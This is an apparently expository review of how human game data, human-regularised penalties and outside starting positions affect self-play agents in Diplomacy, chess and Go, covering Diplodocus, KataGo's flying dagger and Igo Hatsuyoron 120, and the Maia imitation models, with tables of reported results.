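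In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained the DipNet network on more than 150,000 human games, then used it as the starting point for self-play. The resulting agent did better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people, according to the summary in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

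Bakhtin and colleagues tracked this drift during training. They trained one agent, DORA, from scratch, and others from networks that had learned from human games. In each turn of self-play, a proposal network suggests candidate moves, and a one-step lookahead search finds an approximate equilibrium among them. For one of the agents that started from human games, the proposal network used for self-play was frozen after its training on those games. The table gives each agent's average score in games against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human data. An agent as strong as its opponents would score 14.3%.

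| Agent | Training updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, from scratch | 600,000 | 11.0% |
| Human start | 100,000 | 20.5% |
| Human start | 300,000 | 18.6% |
| Human start, frozen proposals | 50,000 | 36.3% |
| Human start, frozen proposals | 100,000 | 34.3% |
| Human start, frozen proposals | 300,000 | 28.4% |

The human start still made a difference after 300,000 updates, since the agent that had it scored well above DORA, although DORA also used another method for finding moves. The fall from 20.5% to 18.6% is within the margin of error, but the fall from 36.3% to 28.4% probably is not, so even the agent with frozen human proposals became less suited to human-like opponents as it trained. Its value network was still learning from self-play, which was enough to change the proposed moves it preferred.

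Freezing the proposals was much more effective than the human start alone, but it is also a strict form of human influence. The agent narrows the network's samples to 50 candidates, and it cannot play a move outside them during self-play, however good that move is. Its training positions stay close to human play partly because it cannot reach many others.

The human start also affected which conventions the agents settled on. The best human-start agent and DORA each scored 2% to 3% when playing alone against six copies of the other. Two DORA agents trained from different random starts did nearly as badly, at 3.2% and 7.5%. Starting weights can therefore have a permanent effect in Diplomacy, where many sets of conventions are stable. Go and chess players don't need to coordinate, so there is less reason to expect a permanent effect in those games.

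### Keeping the pull on

The Diplodocus agents for Diplomacy used the same basic training as DORA but added the human penalty described earlier. The strength of the penalty, λ, varied among the simulated players. It was 0.01 or 0.1 in training Diplodocus-High, and 0.0001 or 0.1 in training Diplodocus-Low, so some players stayed close to human play while others concentrated on winning.

Coverage depends strongly on the size of λ. Suppose again that people enter line B at odds of 1:4, and that B lowers a player's expected score by 0.05, where a win scores 1. Under the earlier rule, in which a move's probability is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), a player with λ = 0.1 would still enter B in about 13,200 of 100,000 games. With λ = 0.01 the number falls to 168, and with λ = 0.0001 B disappears. Unlike a human start, the penalty gives B a share that doesn't shrink with each round, but that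 share can be very small. Players with a strong penalty can keep B in the data even when others would never play it.

In games with a varied group of mostly human-like agents, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. The agent with only a human start averaged 15%, the version with frozen proposals 20%, and DORA 13%. Diplodocus-High also kept predicting human moves accurately as it trained, while DORA and the agent with only a human start moved away from human play. This is the clearest evidence in these papers that a lasting pull toward human play has effects that human-trained starting weights alone do not.

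The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game with one agent and six humans. Diplodocus-High had an average score of 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, and they ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Another agent, BRBot, averaged 23%, but each agent played only 50 games, so this is too close to the Diplodocus scores to tell which is stronger.

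BRBot learned to beat six opponents that imitated people, and its training did not penalize it for departing from human play. Training against imitators is another way to keep human play in the training data, because the opponents' moves (half of the moves in a two-player game, six-sevenths in Diplomacy) stay human-like even after the agent's own moves change. However, this keeps only the positions that such opponents help to create, and BRBot may also have learned to exploit mistakes that imitators make and people don't.

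*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* credits Diplodocus's success partly to a value network that is accurate "in a diversity of situations that arise from strong and human-like players". That accuracy would broaden the positions the agent can handle. But the experiments measured scores and how often the agents predicted human moves, not the value network's errors on different kinds of position. Diplodocus may have done better because it learned to handle more positions, because it understood human conventions, or both.

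### A pull towards self-play in chess

The effect on coverage is easier to see in chess. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) measured how varied an agent's play remained. They took a "searchless" network, which chooses each move from a single evaluation of the position with no tree search, from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained in the style of AlphaZero. They continued its training by self-play and used a frozen copy of the original network as the reference policy.

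Leela's developers had trained that reference on self-play games, not human ones, to reproduce the share of visits a search gave each move. It therefore reflects which moves a strong program's search examines most. This makes the study evidence about how a lasting pull toward a reference affects coverage, but not about the effect of human data. Human material appears only in the evaluation, which included puzzles from the chess website Lichess and an opening book drawn from human play.

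Diplodocus's penalty, D_KL(π ‖ τ), is large when the agent plays moves that the reference rarely plays, but it stays small if the agent puts all its probability on one of the reference's most likely moves. Miłosz and colleagues reversed the order to D_KL(τ ‖ π), which grows without limit as the agent's probability of playing one of the reference's moves approaches zero. They call this method prior-directed exploration because it directs the agent's exploration towards moves to which the reference gives high probability.

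In the example of line B, where the move is worse by 0.05, the agent still plays it in 168 of 100,000 games under the original penalty with a strength of 0.01, and in about 3,400 under the reversed penalty at the same strength. The reversed penalty also adds no penalty for moves that the reference never plays, so it can preserve the variety in the reference without discouraging the agent from playing moves outside it. But it doesn't encourage the agent to look for those moves either.

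The agent generated almost all of its own training positions. Miłosz and colleagues ran 1,024 games in parallel and, at the start, had the reference play up to 60 full moves in each to spread the games over different stages. Every later game began from the normal starting position, with the agent choosing the moves. Each game advanced by one move per training step and could last at most 512 moves, counting each player's moves separately. All the games that the reference had begun were therefore over by about step 512 of 2,000, so the influence of a single round of seeding fades, as the influence of starting weights does. At least 74% of the training positions came from games that the agent had played from the first move.

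Variety here is the number of different four-move sequences from the start of the game, two moves by each side, needed to cover 95% of what an agent would play, estimated by sampling. There are 197,281 legal sequences of this length. The table also gives the change in rating, measured with each agent always choosing its most probable move.

| Training | Sequences needed | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
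| None (the original network) | 15,000 | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty | 1 | +9.8 |
| Self-play, reward for random variety | 4,100 | −5.8 |
| Self-play, penalty D_KL(π ‖ τ) | 700 | +16.2 |
| Self-play, penalty D_KL(τ ‖ π) | 1,400 | +11.7 |

Without a penalty, the agent began with a varied policy and ended with 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence. Chess surely has more than one good way to play the first two moves, so the variety disappeared even among lines of nearly equal value. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's training, this method reinforces whichever moves the agent samples, so the agent gets no evidence about a move it has stopped playing.

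Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the reversed one kept about twice as many sequences as the original. The same was true in three other opening positions, with larger differences in some. But even the reversed penalty left less than a tenth of the original variety, so a lasting penalty slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. The test covers only a few opening positions, with one training run for each method, and doesn't count the positions the agents actually met in training.

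### What a pull cannot supply

A penalty can preserve only what the reference network already contains. Miłosz and colleagues tested the two penalised agents on 6,840 puzzle positions where the reference network had chosen a wrong move. The agents corrected about 41% of the errors where the reference network had given the correct move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where it had given that move less than 5%. The training was short, and longer training might have done better, but the improvement came from raising the probability of moves that the reference network already ranked near the top.

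If the same holds for a reference learned from people, human regularisation would do little for positions that arise only from moves people rarely make. Miłosz and colleagues add that their reference is least reliable in positions unlike those it was trained on, where following it makes least sense. A human-trained policy would have the same problem in a position that no person has reached, because its move probabilities would be guesses based on other positions.

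Bakhtin and colleagues describe a gap of this kind from a real game of two-player Diplomacy, in which France plays against Austria. Their agent, playing France, rated its position as strong. Austria had more than 4 million valid moves, and exactly two of them would dislodge a French army that the agent had evaluated as safe. The agent's proposal network generated neither move, so the agent overrated its position. Human players quickly saw the danger.

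The researchers filled this gap without human games, though human games might also have worked. During training, DORA took moves that already looked good, randomly changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and added the best variation to its candidates if it was an improvement. This raised the agent's rating from 927 to 1,023, while adding random legal moves raised it only to 956. The final agent found Austria's winning move on its own. A targeted search may therefore work as well as human data when the missing move is close to ones the agent already plays.

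### Strength can rise while coverage falls

The unpenalised chess agent played only one opening sequence, yet it was no weaker than the original network, so ratings alone would not have revealed that its play had narrowed. A network can also get better at one kind of position while becoming much worse at whole games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new, difficult puzzles rose from 60% to 68%, far more than with any of the self-play methods, but its rating fell by 258 points.

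Two-player Diplomacy shows that an agent can beat strong human players and still have serious weaknesses. DORA, trained with no human data, averaged a score of 78%, after a correction for luck, against five leading players, including the top-ranked one. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained an adversary against it, starting from DORA's own networks, and the adversary won 90.5% of its games. It still won 85.8% when DORA also searched for new candidate moves during play. Some of this weakness comes from the game itself, because players move simultaneously and an adversary can exploit any imbalance in how a fixed opponent randomises its moves. Go and chess have no hidden simultaneous moves, so an adversary in those games has to find positions that its victim misjudges.

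## Which positions do human games supply that self-play misses?

KataGo offers the most direct evidence on this question because its developers added outside positions partway through a self-play run. The run took 157 days of training between December 2019 and June 2020. According to KataGo's training history, the first 117 days used no outside data, and the developers tried several ways of using it during the last 40. By then KataGo was already stronger than the other well-known open-source Go programs.

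### Starting positions and hints

KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* reports that the experimental networks from this period still learned only from self-play games, but that 5% to 10% of the training drew on human and other outside data. Some games began from an outside position and continued as ordinary self-play. Others used a "hint" position, with a potentially good move that KataGo might not expect. The search always gave that move some exploration noise and examined it more deeply.

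The search formula given earlier shows why a hint can matter. Suppose the policy gives a good but odd move a probability of 0.1%, and the search has spent nearly all its visits on another move. Suppose the search also initially values the odd move 0.1 lower, on a scale from −1 to +1. With k = 1.1, the value in Wu's paper, the search first tries the odd move after about 10,000 visits. If noise raises the probability to 5%, it tries the move after about 30 visits.

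As in ordinary self-play, KataGo learned from its own searches and the results of its own games, not from the moves or results of the human games. If the search found that a hinted move was bad, training would make that move less likely. Human errors in the data therefore did little harm, but a hint also couldn't force KataGo to learn a good move. Even a deeper search may reject a good move if the value network misjudges the positions that follow.

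The outside data was only partly human, and the release note doesn't give the proportions. Any benefit may therefore have come from the other sources.

### Mi Yuting's flying dagger

*Wu Yiming's Flying Dagger* (2018), a forum post, defines a "flying dagger" in Chinese Go as a surprise move, usually in a joseki, that a player has researched in advance and that other professionals have hardly considered. The flying dagger of the Chinese professional Mi Yuting arises after a 3-3 invasion, the corner invasion that AlphaGo Zero also came to play often. In January 2021, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested in *Flying dagger tesujis*, under his forum name lightvector, that Mi Yuting's flying dagger might be even more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two older joseki with many variations. He also said that some lines are very difficult, or outright blind spots, for programs that train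 without help.

Human players have a reason to look for positions their opponents haven't studied, because a prepared surprise works best there. A self-play agent lacks this reason because both sides use the same network. If the network misjudges a line, both sides share the error, so neither can deliberately steer the other into it.

KataGo's trouble with the flying dagger joseki was public by March 2020. In the forum thread *KataGo 7 komi self-play games*, one user was surprised that the program rarely invaded at 3-3. Another replied that it misread the flying dagger, so it undervalued the invasion and usually played elsewhere. Its evaluation started to improve only when the user played the sequence out to a later position, and it was still wrong there.

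If that account is right, the error was self-sustaining:

1. The value network misjudged positions deep in the joseki.
2. The search carried that error back to the 3-3 invasion and gave it fewer visits.
3. The policy learned to invade less often.
4. Fewer self-play games reached the misjudged positions, so the network saw few results that could correct it.

Self-play agents also abandon lines that really are worse, and lose little by doing so. Here the agent avoided the line because of a mistake, and avoiding it kept the mistake from being corrected.

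The mistake didn't have to be large. A third user added five 3-3 variations to one of the games and found that KataGo rated them 0.23 to 0.94 percentage points worse than the moves it had played, which he called "not too dramatic". That is fair as a comment on playing strength, but with the settings used in the earlier calculation (1,600 search steps and k = 1), a deficit of 0.94 points would cut a line's share of games by about 43% per round, leaving 1/270 of it after ten rounds. A deficit of 0.23 points would cut it by about 16% per round.

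Starting some games inside the joseki breaks this loop at the last step, because those games produce results from the misjudged positions even while the policy still avoids the invasion. Once the value network improves, the search can re-evaluate the earlier moves.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other self-play programs trained in the style of AlphaZero, would play the 3-3 invasion on their own, according to the user who explained KataGo's error. Their games could have given KataGo some of the missing positions without any human records. They may not have played the joseki well, though, since Wu's comment about blind spots was about programs in general.

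The developers first responded by adding an option that makes KataGo avoid the joseki. The series of release notes that starts with KataGo's *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)* dates the option to 29 March 2020 and explains that the networks of the time might play the joseki poorly. With the option on, games against Leela Zero and some other programs also had much more varied openings, which makes sense if opponents had been leading KataGo into a joseki that it seldom chose for itself. The option may have prevented some losses, but it did not improve KataGo's judgement of the positions.

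The experimental networks then trained specifically on the flying dagger. Wu hoped that they would understand it "significantly better", but warned that they might still get parts of it wrong. His 2021 post on surprising tactics in the joseki relied heavily on analysis by programs trained this way, though he didn't guarantee that the analysis was correct. He gave no figures for KataGo's errors in the joseki before and after the training.

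### Did the outside positions make KataGo better?

When Wu released the experimental networks, he said they were not necessarily stronger than the last networks trained without outside data. He said some might even be slightly weaker in matches between KataGo networks, perhaps because they had to "spend effort" on shapes that seldom arise there. He hoped they would handle some new kinds of position better, or do better against other opponents, but said this still had to be tested.

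The ratings in the training history are consistent with the first part of this. The developers were training two large networks in parallel, one with 30 blocks of layers and one with 40.

| Day of training | Outside data | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | No | 1,619 | 1,613 |
| 117 | No | 1,643 | 1,687 |
| 129 | Yes | 1,651 | 1,698 |
| 136.5 | Yes | 1,653 | 1,680 |
| 145.5 | Yes | 1,648 | 1,690 |
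| 150 | Yes, with a lower learning rate | 1,759 | 1,788 |
| 157 | Yes, with a still lower learning rate | 1,908 | 1,919 |

In the three weeks before the change, the networks gained 24 and 74 points. In the four weeks after it, they gained 5 and 3. KataGo's release notes give an uncertainty of about 25 points either way for a comparison of networks that April, so the later gains may well be noise. The large jump at the end came when the developers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. They credit the jump to this rather than to the outside data.

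KataGo's progress may have stopped because the learning rate stayed high for a long time, which often stops networks from improving, rather than because of the outside positions. No second copy of the run continued without outside data, so the table cannot separate the two explanations. The ratings also come mostly from games between KataGo's own networks. If neither network tends to invade at 3-3, a match between them will hardly test whether one has learned the flying dagger.

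Wu's view became more favourable over the following months. KataGo's README from mid-2020 described the results as "mixed", with no clear gain in overall strength. The January 2021 version described outside data as still unnecessary for top-level play, but added that it appears to help mildly against some opponents and noticeably in analysing human games. The developers kept using outside data in KataGo's public run, which produced the networks that adversaries attacked in 2022.

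These are the developers' judgements, not results from controlled trials. They deserve some weight, because Wu was closely involved in the training and had little reason to prefer human data after building a program that did so well without it. However, the READMEs don't include the opponents' names, the number of games or a list of the positions where analysis improved. The networks also changed in other ways between the two statements.

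A proper trial would continue training two copies of the day-117 network, one with human starting positions and one with the same share of starts from KataGo's own games. It would then test both on positions of known value that neither had trained on. Part of this could be done with existing networks, because Wu uploaded many intermediate versions. He suggested using them to see how each new kind of outside data had changed KataGo's evaluation of particular positions.

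Wu's guess about effort is plausible, since a network of fixed size can't represent everything equally well. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a more extreme case, a 9×9 network from October 2023. Its developers continued training a KataGo network for a few months on 9×9 positions alone, including large collections of positions that the main networks had misjudged. The result is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks on 9×9, but it will have forgotten how to evaluate other board sizes accurately. The 2020 experiment carried much less risk of this, because at least 90% of the training remained ordinary self-play.

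### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

The week of training on the 120th problem of *Igo Hatsuyoron* took place in 2019, before these experiments. It used outside positions in a much larger share of the games, and the effect is easier to see because those positions all came from one problem.

The problem depends on a rare formation called a *hanezeki*. Wu explains it in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones with a single liberty left, so the opponent could capture it on the next move. But capturing at the wrong moment loses a larger race between other groups, so both players have to leave the string on the board and fight elsewhere. In an ordinary game, a string like that is nearly always lost. Wu says that the formation is so rare in ordinary games that a program trained on them misjudges it badly. (He gives rarity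 as part of the explanation for cyclic groups too, and the developers later added those to the training.)

Training began from the strongest network of KataGo's 19-day run in June 2019 and used the same 28 GPUs, according to Jane Street. About 12% of the self-play games started from the problem's first position, and about 58% from variations in earlier human solutions or in KataGo's own preferred lines. The other 30% were ordinary games, to keep KataGo good at normal play. The developers first split the games evenly between the problem and ordinary play. They soon raised the problem's share, partly because its games start on a half-filled board and end sooner, so they supply fewer positions.

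The developers also made each later position in the variations less likely to be picked, so that every move number came up about equally often. Variations branch, so they contain far more late positions than early ones. If every position led to two others, about half of all positions would come from the final move, where there is almost nothing left to play.

Solving the problem means finding the best possible score for both sides, but an agent trained only to win could ignore small losses of points. The developers therefore also set komi to KataGo's current estimate of the value that would make the position even, plus a random adjustment of about a point, so that a mistake worth one or two points could decide the game.

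After the week-long run, KataGo responded correctly even to differences of a single liberty in the main fights, as far as its developers could tell. It confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found. One of the strangest, a move called the *guzumi*, appeared only in the last few days, so a shorter run might have missed it. KataGo also found what seem to be mistakes in some side variations of the human analysis, or simpler ways to refute those variations.

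KataGo's new moves changed the answer to the problem. The best human line had Black winning by three points, but KataGo estimated that White would win by two, or at least by one. The exact margin was uncertain partly because KataGo didn't yet support Japanese rules, which can change the score by a point. Thomas Redecker, who worked with Wu on the problem, traces the effect of individual moves in *Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2019)*. In his Semeai Variation (a *semeai* is a capturing race), KataGo's moves on the right side turned a two-point win for Black into a one-point win for White. In the Capture Variation, similar moves reduced White's win from six points to one.

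KataGo was still unreliable in some lines. In a few, its estimate was far too confident, or not confident enough, compared with the result when the developers played the line out. In others, it needed tens of thousands of search steps to find what seemed to be the right move.

In *Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021)*, Redecker describes analysing the main line with a newer network and noticing that one exchange could also begin from the other direction. KataGo's training did not seem to have covered that sequence much. So even when most of the training games start from a single problem, an agent can miss lines close to the ones it has learned, because its policy still determines which continuations it plays.

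Work on the problem continued for years. A volunteer known as Friday9i trained a larger network on it for close to a year and released the network in February 2022. By then, according to the Go Magic interview, the main line was 205 moves long and ended with White one point ahead. Wu says that people also built on KataGo's first discoveries, using the program to test their ideas, and that for a while people and the program together were slightly better than either alone.

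The training worked, but it took one week on 28 GPUs. That is 196 GPU-days, more than a third of what KataGo needed to go from random play to the strength of the starting network. An agent could not prepare for every unusual shape this way, and the developers asked whether another method could be more general or need less compute.

The run is also weak evidence about ordinary human games, because the missing positions came from a composed problem that analysts spent years exploring. The problem is built around hanezeki, a shape that hardly ever occurs in play. An archive of professional or amateur games might contain almost no examples of it, in which case pretraining on the archive would leave KataGo's blind spot in place.

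### Openings, mistakes and lopsided games

Ordinary human games can plausibly give self-play at least three kinds of position: human openings, positions that follow mistakes, and positions where one side is far ahead.

The evidence is strongest for openings. The flying dagger is an identifiable sequence, there is a plausible reason why KataGo avoided it, and the developers used training aimed at correcting the error. But they already knew where the problem was. Without that knowledge, they would be training on an archive of human games spread over many openings, most of which KataGo probably already handled well, and the archive might include only a few examples of the variations it misjudged.

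The main evidence on positions after mistakes is KataGo's reported improvement in analysing human games. Amateurs often want a program to review games in which both players have made large errors, and strong self-play agents seldom make such errors. These positions were probably among those where KataGo improved, but the README doesn't report them separately from unusual openings. Problem 120 gives some support, because KataGo also started games from faulty human lines and learned to refute some of them. Random moves can produce positions after mistakes too, as they did for *Giraffe* in chess, but human mistakes have the advantage of being ones an opponent might actually make, such as misreading a capturing race.

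The case for human data is weakest for lopsided games. Human archives include many of these, such as the handicap games in AlphaGo's KGS archive, but KataGo was already popular for handicap play in 2019, before it used any outside data in its main training. Jane Street attributes this to KataGo's changed objective, which is to improve the score as well as win. When a program is far behind, every move looks almost certain to lose, so an agent that cares only about winning has no basis for choosing between them. KataGo can still tell good moves from bad ones by their effect on the score. In March 2020, the developers changed its settings to make it play more solidly when it receives handicap stones, again without human games.

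Some bad play in unfamiliar positions therefore comes from the agent's objective, and more examples of those positions might not fix it. Training purely for strength may make the problem worse. A small KataGo network from September 2025 seems to have been tuned for matches against other superhuman programs, and according to its description in KataGo's list of extra networks, it may play poor moves when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations.

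## Do models trained only to imitate people know a wider range of positions?

Some networks are trained only to predict human moves, without any self-play. They show what human games contain and how much of it a network can learn, but not what human pretraining adds to self-play, because later self-play might build on what the network learned from people or overwrite it.

To say that a network "knows" a position can mean that it has trained on similar positions or that it evaluates the position correctly. A network trained only to imitate people could have trained on similar positions and still evaluate this one incorrectly.

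### Maia and its successors

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained Maia, the best-known imitator in chess, on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained nine separate networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games in which both players belonged to its band. The average Lichess rating is 1525, so most of these players were ordinary amateurs.

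Maia has a policy and a value output like AlphaZero's, but it plays its most probable move without search. Adding a short search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. The main test is move-matching, the share of positions in which a program picks the move that the human played. Maia's networks matched 46% to 53% of moves, and each did best on players rated close to the band it was trained on. The best version of Leela Chess Zero, the self-play engine, matched 46%, and versions of Stockfish with limited search depth matched 33% to 41%.

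The weakest version of Leela, from early in its training, matched at most 26% of human moves. This suggests that a half-trained program and a human beginner make quite different mistakes, so a self-play agent's early games may not contain the same positions as beginners' games, even though the agent also plays badly at first.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also excluded the fastest games, in which each player has a minute or less, and every move made after either player's clock fell below 30 seconds. This filtering is sensible for predicting deliberate moves, but it narrows the range of positions in the training data. Hurried play produces odd positions, as do games between beginners and masters, which the rating bands exclude.

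Later versions reversed some of these choices. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input, and over-sampled games between players of different strength. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) trained Maia-3 on fast "blitz" games from January 2023 to July 2025, resampled so that all skill levels counted equally. On a shared test of 884,049 positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The previous best was 55.9%, by Allie, a larger network from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Maia-3's input includes the seven previous positions as well as the current one, which may explain part of its lead over Maia-2.

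Other recent work builds on these models. *UniMaia* (2026) steers a human-like chess policy with written prompts. *Matilda* (2026) models how strong players and individuals depart from the predictions of Maia-3, which it describes as the most accurate predictor of human moves.

A model that predicts human moves better doesn't necessarily handle a wider range of positions. The shared test consists of ordinary blitz games, excluding the first ten moves and moves made in time trouble. Its score is an average, like the others discussed earlier, so failure on a rare kind of position would barely change it. The original Maia study didn't test the models on rare positions or against an adversary.

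### KataGo's human network

The closest equivalent in Go is the Human SL (supervised learning) network, which KataGo's developers released in July 2024. According to KataGo's list of extra networks, it was trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of all ranks and periods. A user can set it to predict how a player of a given rank would move, how a professional would have moved in a given year, or how people play in handicap games.

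The network therefore covers at least two kinds of position that were scarce in AlphaGo Zero's games: older joseki and positions from games that start with one side far ahead. However, the whole games it plays won't exactly match the archive, because an imitator's small errors lead it away from the positions that people reach.

The developers suggest using the human network to help choose which mistakes a player should study. Suppose a player reviews a game and finds two equally bad mistakes. If the network predicts that even a somewhat stronger player would probably have made the first, the second may be more worth studying. The network has learned to estimate how common each mistake is, but a teaching tool still needs ordinary KataGo to identify the moves as mistakes.

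### What weaker players' games add

Weaker players' games should hold more varied positions than experts' games, because there is usually more than one way to go wrong. Tang and colleagues' results give some indirect support. They tested each program's move-matching on three groups of players, from weakest to strongest:

| Program | Skilled | Advanced | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
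| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Both engines agree less with the weaker players. The difference looks small at a single move but compounds over a game. If agreement at each move were independent of earlier moves, masters would match Leela's choice for ten moves in a row about six times as often as the weakest group would. Weaker players' games therefore depart earlier from the lines a self-play agent prefers, although the new positions may still be of a familiar kind.

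Amateur archives contain many positions that follow mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected 182 million blunders to train a separate network to predict them, defining a blunder as any move that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They used only games that already had Stockfish evaluations, about a tenth of the total. Each blunder led to a position that a strong self-play agent would seldom allow.

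This variety has limits. The Maia networks for the 1100 and 1900 bands choose the same move in 65% of positions, so players of very different strength share many habits. Weak players are also trying to win, so their games may not contain large cyclic groups either.

Individual positions also tend to appear only a few times each. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept only positions that had come up more than ten times, they had about 1.2 million left, almost all from the beginning or end of the game.

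### The usual move and the right move

Imitation training pushes a network's probability for each move towards the share of players who chose it. Suppose 70% of players fall into a trap in some position. A perfect imitator gives the losing move a probability of 70%, and if it always plays its most probable move, it falls into the trap every time. Training on more games of the same kind would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake.

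The problem is smaller when players make different mistakes. If 40% find the right move and the rest are divided among six wrong ones, the right move is still the most common. This probably explains why the strongest version of Leela matched at most 46% of the moves that people played but agreed with Maia's most probable move in 57% to 63% of positions. Maia's top choice is a kind of majority vote, which removes many individual errors but keeps the errors that most players share.

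Maia's value output has a similar weakness. It learns to predict who will win among players of a certain strength, which can differ from who would win with perfect play. If White has a forced win that 1100-rated players rarely find, a value network trained on their games will rate the position as roughly even, which is correct for those players.

Models trained only on human games also have little chance to learn what follows good moves that people rarely consider. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its move 37 against Lee Sedol. If an archive contained 10,000 games that reached the same position, about one would include that move, which is far too few to learn what happens next.

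Setting the network to imitate stronger players helps only partly. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the rating setting in 27% of a random sample of positions for Maia-2 and in 1% for the original Maia networks. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure, but the results mean that raising the rating does not reliably produce better moves in a particular position.

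Human judgement can still help fix a self-play agent's blind spots. In positions where the agent is badly wrong and most people are right, even the usual human move would be an improvement. But an imitator will be right in those positions only if the games it was trained on include enough of them.

### Human positions with Stockfish's evaluations

A network can also learn from human positions without copying human moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) extracted about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after it, which gave 15.3 billion evaluations, about 29 per position. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these evaluations and, without any search, reached a blitz rating of 2895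 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

The people in these games determined only which positions the network was trained on. Even the method that the experiments call "behavioural cloning" copies Stockfish's moves, not human ones. Maia also learned from Lichess games, but its networks imitate the human players, who were rated between 1100 and 1999. The DeepMind network was much larger, but most of the difference in strength must come from the labels, because even a perfect imitator would play no better than the moves it copies, apart from the benefit of majority voting. Positions from amateur games can therefore support very strong play if something better than an amateur evaluates them.

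Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much the frequency of positions matters. They normally removed duplicate positions, so the network trained on a rare position as often as on a popular opening. They then trained a second network on the same positions but drew each one as often as it occurred in the original games. Both networks had 9 million parameters and used positions from a million games.

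| How often positions were drawn | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| As often as in human games | 49.9% | 48.2% |

This is a large effect for a change that added no new positions. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that equal sampling helps because the network sees more diverse data. The tests favour equal sampling somewhat, since puzzles are unusual positions and the second test also had its duplicates removed. But blind spots also occur in unusual positions, so these tests are more relevant here than a test on typical games.

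The result suggests a risk in ordinary human pretraining, which usually uses games without filtering them. Even if an archive includes a rare kind of position, the network may get too little training on it because so much of the training goes to the same popular openings. Removing duplicates is an easy remedy, although it can't help with positions that the archive lacks.

Scoring every legal move also extends the data one step beyond the human games, because a move's score is a judgement of the position after it. Most of those moves were bad and nobody had played them. With positions from the same number of games, a network trained this way was 235 rating points stronger than one trained only on evaluations of the positions themselves, but it also had about 29 times as much data. When both had 40 million examples, the advantage disappeared. This suggests that the extra step helped in ordinary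 play because it supplied more examples rather than stranger ones.

The same experiments provide no evidence that training on human positions is necessary. Leela's value network, which comes from self-play, solved 95.9% of a larger set of 10,000 puzzles without deeper search, and the 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4%. AlphaZero's value network solved 82.0%, while a fully trained 9-million-parameter network solved 88.9%. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons, because the programs differ in size, design and training. Still, Leela's score suggests that an agent can learn to handle puzzle positions through self-play.

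Training on human positions also did not make the DeepMind network reliable against all opponents. Its rating was 2299 when it played mostly other programs, about 600 points lower than against people. The two groups' ratings may not be comparable, but a chess master who looked at the games found occasional tactical mistakes that may be more damaging against programs. The network also nearly always plays the same move in the same position, so Ruoss and colleagues could not rule out that an opponent could find weaknesses by playing it repeatedly.

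The labels caused another weakness. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded the chance of winning as 100%, whether the mate took three moves or thirty. Many moves therefore scored equally well in overwhelmingly won positions, and the network sometimes switched between plans until it drew or even lost. Adding more won positions with the same labels would not have fixed this. Go programs trained only to win have a similar problem when they are far behind, which KataGo's developers reduced by changing its objective.

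### Do people and self-play agents visit different positions?

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, come fairly close to the comparison suggested earlier, of how often each kind of position occurs in human games and in self-play. They counted how often AlphaZero-style agents visited each position in Connect Four and Pentago, two simpler board games, and ranked the positions from most to least common. The frequency S of the position with rank n roughly followed a power law:

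S(n) ∝ 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0

The most common position is presumably the empty board, which occurs in every game. The millionth most common position then occurs in about one game in a million if α = 1, and about one in 63,000 if α = 0.8. Earlier studies found similar curves for openings in human chess and Go, with a similar exponent in Go.

Human and self-play data both have a few very common positions and a long tail of rare ones. But Neumann and Gros show that random play produces nearly the same frequency curve, because the curve's shape comes from the way games branch. Two players could follow the same curve without having any positions in common after the first move. The human figures also come from different games than the self-play figures. The similarity therefore doesn't show whether human games cover the rare positions in self-play.

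Their study is more informative about rare positions. In Connect Four, a conventional solver can work out the true result of any position, so Neumann and Gros could measure the agents' real errors. The value networks were generally less accurate on rarer positions, even though the solver needed far less time for those, which suggests that the errors came from lack of practice rather than difficulty. This supports the idea that an agent misjudges what it seldom sees, and a network trained on human games should have the same problem with positions that are rare in human play.

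The variety of positions the agents visited also depended heavily on how randomly they chose moves. When they almost always played their preferred move, a few repeated games accounted for 75% to 90% of positions visited.

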